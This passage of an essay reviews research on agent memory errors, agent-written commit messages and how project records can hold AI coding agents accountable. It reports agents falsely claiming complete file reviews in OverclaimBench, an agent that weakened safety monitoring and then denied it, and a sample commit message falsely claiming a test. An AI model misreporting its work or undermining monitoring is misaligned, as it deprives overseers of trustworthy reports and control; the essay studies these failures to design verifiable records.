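In the chain experiment, agents repeated wrong facts in more than half of cases, even though each had just made its own attempt. *KEEPER*, by Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), follows a false claim of this kind step by step. A small model acted in a simulated environment and, after every action, rewrote a short memory from the previous version and what it had just observed.

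At one point the memory placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The new observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, and it repeated that claim while further observations showed an empty pot. The claim eventually became vague and disappeared, but the model never recorded that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the wrong location came back.

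Choi and colleagues chose this run after looking at the results, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. They also tried four additional training objectives. The best one raised the agent's average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0, but they didn't measure whether it reduced inherited errors. An agent can score better and still keep the same false claims if they don't affect the task.

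### Errors that return through the work

After a false rule is deleted from the notes, the log still records what agents did while following it. A model that later draws lessons from the log can arrive at the same rule again, which Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

Their remedy is to keep the logs and outcomes of past tasks but not the rules drawn from them. For each new task, the system retrieves logs of similar tasks and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model turn them into advice. It discards the advice after the task. They tested this with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science tasks, updating the memory over ten rounds.

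| What the memory keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Rules drawn from logs | 49.0% |
| Logs and rules | 49.3% |
| Logs | 53.5% |
| Logs, with temporary advice for each task | 59.9% |

Temporary advice gave the best result in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. It also needed slightly fewer model calls per task than the other methods, about 9.3 on average compared with 9.5 for logs alone.

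A more direct comparison changed only whether the same system stored the advice. The system did better in all four settings when it discarded the advice. The gain was largest for Llama-4-Scout, the weaker of the two models, which succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when the system discarded the advice and 26.7% when the system stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains were 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points.

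These results justify caution about storing derived rules, but they don't show that errors reproduce themselves. Stored advice could do harm simply because agents apply it to the wrong tasks. Discarding the advice also doesn't fully remove the suspected feedback loop, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou acknowledge, because the logs still contain actions that agents took under bad advice.

The study's evidence for the loop itself comes from an audit of stored rules. The researchers called a rule suspect if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from work done under a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves, by 55 percentage points in one setting. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because rules retrieved for hard tasks would look harmful, and so would new rules drawn from those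 tasks. The researchers also lacked the counts behind the percentages, and they describe the result only as an association.

They also tested the immediate effect of bad advice, using 30 tasks with everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% with no advice, 40% with useful advice and 20% with deliberately wrong advice. The difference between no advice and wrong advice is one task. To test reproduction directly, researchers would need to plant a false rule, let an agent work under it, delete the rule, and count how often a model derives it again from the agent's logs, compared with logs from agents that never saw the rule.

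### Repetition without independent evidence

When a system stores lessons from several agents, the number of agents that report a claim can be a poor guide to whether to trust it. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, point out that five agents may repeat a claim because they all read the same outdated note. They built GovMem, a filter that checks whether the reports behind a claim share a source, a prompt or a tool, then stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

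On artificial test data, 59.7% of stored claims were bad when every repeated claim was stored. Counting distinct sources did no better, at 62.5%, because distinct sources can still depend on one another. With GovMem the figure was 4.0%, which was to be expected because the artificial data were built around the signals that GovMem checks for.

A test on 120 claims from the researchers' own projects is more informative. People judged which claims were safe to store.

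| Method | Stored claims that were unsafe | Safe claims stored automatically | Claims sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every claim | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Check the source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Send every claim without independent support to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |

The simple rule in the last row was almost exactly as safe as GovMem, stored nearly twice as many of the safe claims, and needed less human work. Knowing where each claim came from seems to matter more than using a complicated method to weigh it.

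In a subset of 83 claims, 15% of those with independent support were labelled unsafe, compared with 84% of the rest, whose support was copied, shared, untrustworthy or of unknown origin. Part of this difference comes from the labelling instructions, which allowed people to label a claim safe only if its support was independent or somebody had explicitly verified it, so a true claim with copied support could still count as unsafe.

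Coding agents' logs gave the worst results. Two reviewers examined 133 claims from the logs of two open-source coding agents and found none that a system could safely store without review. They rejected 114 and left 19 for further checking. The rejected claims included all 11 that an automatic check had approved as verified. The supposed verification was typically standard output from a testing program, a list of files or the agent's own commentary on its debugging. The researchers had picked the 133 claims because they looked risky or borderline, so the rejection rate doesn't represent coding agents' notes in general. The reviewers disagreed about 41% of the claims, mostly over whether to reject them or investigate further.

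Qi and colleagues found that repetition is a poor basis for storing a claim. They had prepared but not run a test of whether bad stored claims mislead later agents, so their results do not show whether agents are more likely to believe a claim they find in several places. This would be easy to test in a software project, where one agent often writes the commit message, the pull-request description and the progress note for the same change.

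### Commit histories as training data

Records written by models can also affect later records through training, though more slowly. Developers train language models on public code and its history, and researchers use commit messages from the same projects as references for scoring. If models wrote many of those messages, later models will learn from earlier models' habits.

The best measurement of how many commits coding agents wrote comes from *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), which searched commits from 1,226 established open-source projects for the signatures that five agents leave, such as a line that names Claude as co-author. Between June 2025 and August 2026, 169,761 of 2.82 million commits (6.0%) had such a signature. Claude Code made 83% of these.

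The true share is higher, because developers can switch the signatures off and the study left out OpenAI's Codex, whose commits couldn't be recognised this way. Other counts suggest the share is also rising, although they cover pull requests and different sets of projects. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) puts the share of pull requests co-authored by an agent at 2% in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026, across a million repositories of critical open-source software. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found visible signs of an agent in 21% of a small sample of 1,805 recent public pull requests.

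Models' share of the text is probably larger than their share of the commits. In a typical project in the study by Horikawa and colleagues, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median message without a signature had 10. Across the whole collection, multiplying each group's number of commits by its median message length gives an estimate that signed agent commits contain about 29% of all the words. The estimate is rough because medians ignore the few very long messages in each group.

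Nobody can reliably remove agents' unsigned messages afterwards. Horikawa and colleagues trained programs to recognise agents' commits after masking the signatures. The best program found half of them, but two thirds of the commits it flagged had no agent signature before masking. It relied mainly on the length of the message and the size of the change. Among commits of similar size from the same project, it recognised Claude Code's commits not much better than chance. Messages without a signature have also become longer since language models came into use, perhaps because models wrote some of them.

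The traces AI agents leave also differ from tool to tool. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, had to search for some agents by email address, others by a suffix on the developer's name, and others by text in the commit message. The last method found 385,668 commits containing "Generated by Replit."

No published study seems to have measured how many messages in a commit-message benchmark came from models. CommitBench, which Zeng and colleagues used, excludes bot-generated messages. A filter based on bot accounts would remove messages from GitHub Copilot's agent, which has its own account, but not messages that Claude Code wrote under a developer's name.

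Wu and colleagues often found human-written references to be poor, so model-written ones would not necessarily be worse. But if an earlier model wrote the reference, a high score means that the new model writes like the earlier one, and the new model loses no points for habits they share, such as leaving out the reason for a change.

#### What model collapse implies

Research on "model collapse" shows that models can deteriorate when they learn from their own output. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) had four small code models write programs, trained each model further on 5,000 of its own programs, and repeated this for five rounds. In some versions of the experiment, a filter chose which programs to keep. The table shows how many problems one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, solved on two standard programming tests.

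| Stage | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| After five rounds, no filter | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| After five rounds, only code that compiles | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| After five rounds, code the model itself rated best | 12.2% | 7.1% |

All four models ended below their starting point with every filter. Song and colleagues show mathematically how self-review can stop working. If p(c) is the chance that the model writes program c for a given task, and r(c) is the chance that the reviewer accepts it, the share of c in the next round's training data is:

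$$q(c)=\frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'}p(c')\,r(c')}$$

When the reviewer is equally likely to accept anything the model writes, r cancels out and q equals p, so the review changes nothing. The paper concludes that training needs checks from outside the model. The final scores only partly support this conclusion, because self-review gave the best HumanEval+ result for three of the four models. Neither kind of filter prevented the decline.

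These experiments don't show that commit messages will collapse. The models were small, they generated code, and after the first round they trained only on their own output or that of earlier versions. Developers who train on public histories still have decades of human-written messages and can check each message against its diff. Song and colleagues summarise earlier research in which the damage occurs mainly when training includes neither real data nor a strong outside check.

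An agent that copies a false line about the login service from a progress file passes on that specific error. A model trained on millions of commit messages is unlikely to learn that particular claim, but it may learn how commit messages usually look. Collapse research has found that rare kinds of output disappear first. In commit messages, those would include rejected alternatives and outside constraints, which people seldom recorded even before models took over the writing. No one has tested whether training on models' messages makes these details rarer still. Testing it would require knowing which messages models wrote, and Horikawa and colleagues conclude that tools have to record this when they make the commit.

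## What accountability requires of a project record

Suppose users start losing their sessions again a year after the login fix, and an engineer has to find out how the code got this way. The agent's session ended long ago, so the engineer has to answer the questions below from whatever the project kept.

| Question | Best evidence | What the agent's own account can add |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acted? | Log, and the name of the person who accepted the change | A credit line in the commit |
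| What changed? | Diff | A quick summary |
| Why? | The request, issue or discussion | Reasons that nobody wrote down elsewhere |
| What did the author check? | Log | Which checks mattered |
| What remained unfinished? | Often only the account | Known gaps and doubts |

A log lists the tests that ran, but not the ones that should have run. Logs therefore can't replace written accounts, even though logs are better evidence on most points.

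### Standards and law

ISO 15489-1, the International Organization for Standardization's records-management standard (ISO, 2016), lists four characteristics of a record that can serve as authoritative evidence: authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. The standard covers records of any form in any technological environment, so an organisation can apply it to commits and progress notes.

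A record is authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be, and that the stated author created it at the stated time. By default, Git doesn't provide this proof, because whoever makes a commit can enter any author name and date. A cryptographic signature ties the commit to a key, but an agent working on a developer's computer may be able to sign with the developer's key.

A reliable record is a full and accurate account that people can depend on later. ISO recommends that people with direct knowledge of the facts, or systems that routinely do the work, create it during or soon after the event. An agent that describes its own change has direct knowledge of it, unlike a tool that drafts a message from the diff.

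Integrity means that a record is complete and unaltered, and that any authorised addition or deletion is marked and traceable. Git protects integrity well because it calculates each commit's identifier from the commit's contents, including the message and the previous commit's identifier. Rewriting an old message therefore changes every later identifier, and other people's copies no longer match. A progress file that agents overwrite has this protection only if each version is committed.

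A useable record is one that people can find, retrieve and interpret in a reasonable time, and that links to related records. A session log in one developer's home folder is no longer useable once the developer leaves with the laptop.

The European Union's AI Act offers a model for project records, although it doesn't apply to most of them. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. An ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system. Even when a team builds a hiring tool, the logging duty covers the tool's operation, not the commits that went into it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027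 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

The Act is a useful model in that it requires automatic logs rather than the system's own description of what it did. But its six-month minimum for keeping them would be too short for the login investigation, which began after a year.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent's claim that its work is complete counts as evidence only if the agent would probably have written something else about incomplete work. Bayes' rule expresses this:

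$$\frac{P(\text{complete}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{incomplete}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{complete})}{P(\text{incomplete})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{complete})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{incomplete})}$$

OverclaimBench, a test in which agents reviewed large collections of files, shows how weak a claim of completeness can be as evidence. Agents opened every file in 32.1% of runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 35.9%. Under the most favourable assumption, that every agent that opened all the files also claimed a complete review, the last fraction in the formula is about 1.9. A claim of completeness then raises the chance that the agent opened every file from 32% to 47%, so it is still wrong more often than right. Reports on shorter and easier tasks are probably better evidence, but in either case a log of opened files shows directly whether the agent opened them all.

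Asking the agent to confirm its account adds little, because a misunderstanding that affected the first answer will probably affect the second. An agent may also deny what it did. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. Separate software has to write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it, because a log the agent can write or edit is only another account from the agent.

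### Who or what made the commit

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, the census of 180 million repositories, searched for agents' configuration files as well as their account addresses, name suffixes and message text. A configuration file shows that somebody set up an agent, but not which commits the agent made.

Looking for only one kind of trace misses most of AI models' work. In the October 2025 snapshot, only 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 Claude Code commits the census found came from Claude's own account. GitHub Copilot was even harder to trace in the December 2024 snapshot, where configuration files revealed it in 92,276 projects but fewer than 0.5% of commits had any sign of it.

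Credit to an agent can also disappear when a project accepts a pull request, because many projects combine all its commits into one (a squash merge). The AIDev collection lists pull requests by OpenAI's Codex in 84,704 repositories, but the census could identify Codex from commits in only 37 of them. But searching only pull requests misses 79% of the repositories where Claude Code can be identified from commits.

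When code is credited to an AI, the credit is usually right. In hand-checked samples from the 2026 snapshot, every match by account was correct, as were 90.5% of matches by message text and 86.8% of matches by name suffix. Some of the false matches were people named Claude. A missing credit is almost no evidence that a person wrote the code. Khosravani and Mockus, who carried out the census, call for a standard way to record AI involvement in Git.

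For Linux 7.0, the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* similarly asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, a patch from July 2026, Brauner proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM," arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. When Corbet (2026) circulated the patch for comment, at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting changes.

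Corbet recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the commits it had helped with if a court ruling on copyright went against it, or if it turned out to be prone to introducing certain security flaws. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested recording what the model had done, such as "design, codegen, tests." Reviewers would learn more from this, but it wouldn't help anyone searching for one model's mistakes.

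Layton (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, wanted to drop the attribution line because not everybody used it and its purpose was unclear. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that the line helped reviewers decide how to read a change. By October Kroah-Hartman supported removal too, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in test versions of Linux 7.3 had the line, although developers believed AI use was much wider. By early November, the policy on the kernel's website no longer contained the requirement.

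Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that this information should go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes, instead of the commit message. Reviewers will see the cover letter, but Git doesn't store it with each commit, so a later investigator would have to search the mailing-list archive.

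LPAR objects that nobody will easily be able to tell whether a model wrote the code that caused a serious defect. The old line didn't make that possible either. If models had helped with 30% of all commits and contributors had labelled only 10% of all commits, about 22% of the unlabelled ones would have involved a model.

The current Linux kernel documentation requires the person who submits a change to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. An AI assistant that fixes a bug must also state if it could not build or test the fix. An investigator can therefore find out who is responsible for a change and perhaps what was not tested, but often not whether a model wrote it. The signature shows that someone accepted responsibility, but not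 how closely they read the code.

### Scoring a record claim by claim

An evaluation of records for accountability should measure whether an investigator could rely on them. It could work like this:

1. List the facts a later reader needs, using the request, the diff and the log. Do this before reading the message, because it is easy to overlook what a fluent message omits.
2. Split the message into separate claims.
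3. Check each claim against the diff, the log or the request, and label it supported, contradicted or unsupported.
4. Mark each reason as recorded or inferred. An inferred reason doesn't count as supported, however plausible it is.
5. Weight each claim and each needed fact by the harm an error or omission could do.

Two scores follow:

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{\text{weight of supported claims}}{\text{weight of all claims}}$$

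$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\text{weight of needed facts stated correctly}}{\text{weight of all needed facts}}$$

A hypothetical commit message for the login fix reads: "Refresh the login token on any 4xx error to stop users losing their session. Tested with an expired token and a slow-starting login service." Here, "4xx" means any code from 400 to 499. The log contains a test with an expired token but none with a slow-starting service.

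In the next table, a weight of 3 means an error or omission could lead to an outage or a security flaw, 2 means it could cause someone hours of extra work, and 1 means it would do little harm.

| Claim or needed fact | Evidence | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any code in the 400s triggers a refresh | Diff | Supported | 2 |
| The aim is to stop users losing their session | Request | Supported (recorded reason) | 1 |
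| The author tested an expired token | Log | Supported | 2 |
| The author tested a slow-starting service | Log | Contradicted | 3 |
| The login service uses its codes inconsistently | Request | Omitted | 2 |
| Nobody should narrow the range without checking the service | Request | Omitted | 3 |

The four claims have a total weight of 8, and the supported ones have a weight of 5, so faithfulness is 5/8, or 63%. The needed facts, which include the fact that the slow start is untested, have a total weight of 13. The message states facts with a total weight of 5, so coverage is 5/13, or 38%.

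For the overlap score, suppose the human reference has the same first sentence and continues, "Tested with an expired token. Not tested with a slow-starting login service." The two messages differ by only a few words, but one of them is "not." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, 23 of the generated message's 24 words also appear in the reference, as do 21 of its 23 two-word sequences, 19 of its 22 three-word sequences and 17 of its 21 four-word sequences. The penalty for being two words shorter multiplies the score by 0.92, giving a BLEU score of 0.81.

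By contrast, a true message in different words might read, "Fetch a new pass whenever the service replies 4xx, so long jobs keep their session. Checked one expired token, but not a slow start."

| Message | BLEU | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about testing | 0.81 | 63% | 38% |
| True, in different words | 0 | 100% | 62% |

The reference in this example is accurate, so a poor reference doesn't explain BLEU's failure. A checker with only the diff would also have missed the false claim.

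The two scores should stay separate, and a record should fail if it contains a contradicted claim of weight 3, whatever its total. Otherwise an agent could raise its score despite a dangerous error by adding many true claims about minor matters.

The main objection to this method is that choosing the weights and listing the needed facts require judgement. Annotators had trouble agreeing even on the simpler question of whether a message was false. Two people should therefore prepare the lists independently for some of the records and publish how often they agree. The method is also slow. A model can do part of the checking, since FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in agents' work reports, but somebody still has to look for omissions.

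To limit the work, a project can check a random sample of its records. If 2% of all the records contained a serious false claim, the chance of finding none in a sample of 149 would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. Finding none is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 2%, provided that the checkers don't miss errors.

### Remedies and their costs

Stetsenko's Lore proposal addresses omissions by adding labelled lines to the commit message, using a standard Git feature called trailers. Besides the constraints, rejected alternatives and tests in the login example, authors can record how confident they are, how much of the program the change might affect, and how easily someone could undo it. All the labels are optional, and programs can search them.

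Stetsenko expects the extra work for people to be small, because agents already have this information when they make a commit and people would only need to review it. But Stetsenko acknowledges that people may approve poor records without reading them, and that the format "does not solve the trust problem." A line that begins with "Tested" is still only the agent's claim, though the label makes the claim easier to find and check.

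The labels could also cause errors. An agent that considered only one solution might invent a rejected alternative to fill the space, and a reader could not detect this from the diff. Warnings to future editors may also become outdated. In Nakayashiki's experiment, agents looked up the source of a firm ban only about a fifth of the time, so an outdated warning in a commit could influence many later sessions. A date and a link to the evidence would at least help an agent that does check.

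Nobody has yet published a test of whether Lore helps. Stetsenko proposes having two teams do the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with conventional messages. With only one team per method, a difference in skill could explain any result. Randomly assigning many separate tasks to agents with and without Lore records would be more convincing and would probably take less time.

Linking claims to evidence helps expose false claims about testing. Instead of writing only "Tested with an expired token," the agent would add the identifiers of the test run and of the exact version it tested, and a program could confirm that both exist and match. Better still, a separate server could run the tests and publish the result, so that nobody depends on the agent to report it.

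The project has to keep the logs for as long as anyone might need them. Agents' logs can contain passwords and private conversations, so someone has to remove those, and under ISO's standard the removal should itself be recorded. A link to a log shows that a test ran, but not that it was the right test. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong copy of a project, for example, could have linked to 225 passing tests.

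For progress notes, the best-supported remedy is to write each new summary from the raw logs instead of from the previous summary. In the chain experiment, this recovered 61% of the loss for one model. It costs more as the project grows because there is more to read each time. A project could save money by doing this only at major milestones, but errors might then spread through several sessions before the next rewrite from the logs.

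An independent checker can compare claims with logs before a record becomes permanent. It should receive the original evidence, not just the agent's account, and preferably run on a different model, since two copies of one model may misread a log in the same way. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the most accurate checker wrote about 523 tokens for each correct answer, while the other five wrote between 172 and 263. People's time is still likely to cost more than the computing. If the writer is already accurate, most alarms will be false, so it makes sense to check only the claims that could do serious harm.

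Linking claims about tests to the runs they are based on seems the best of these remedies to start with, because a simple program can verify the links without anyone having to trust a second model's judgement.

### The comparison with human records

Holding models to a standard that people have rarely met may seem unfair. About 44% of human commit messages in one study lacked sufficient detail, 14% in another were blank, and only about 6% of the CommitSuite commits stated both what changed and why. Raters who saw only the diff and the linked issue also scored human messages lower for correctness than messages from recent models.

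Human carelessness has also distorted research. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Herzig and Zeller in which up to 20% of bug fixes involved multiple changes, so at least 16.6% of source files were linked to the wrong bug reports.

These figures are a good reason to let models help with commit messages, especially where people would otherwise leave them blank. But the figures mostly concern missing detail, which is less likely to mislead a reader than a false statement. People who still work on the project and remember a change can also usually explain it later, whereas an agent's reasons may be lost when its session ends unless someone has kept the log.

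It is unclear whether people overstate their testing less often than agents do. Nobody can check most human claims about testing, because programmers seldom leave a full log of what they ran. Agents do leave one, so a project that keeps its agents' logs could have records that are easier to verify than those of most human teams.
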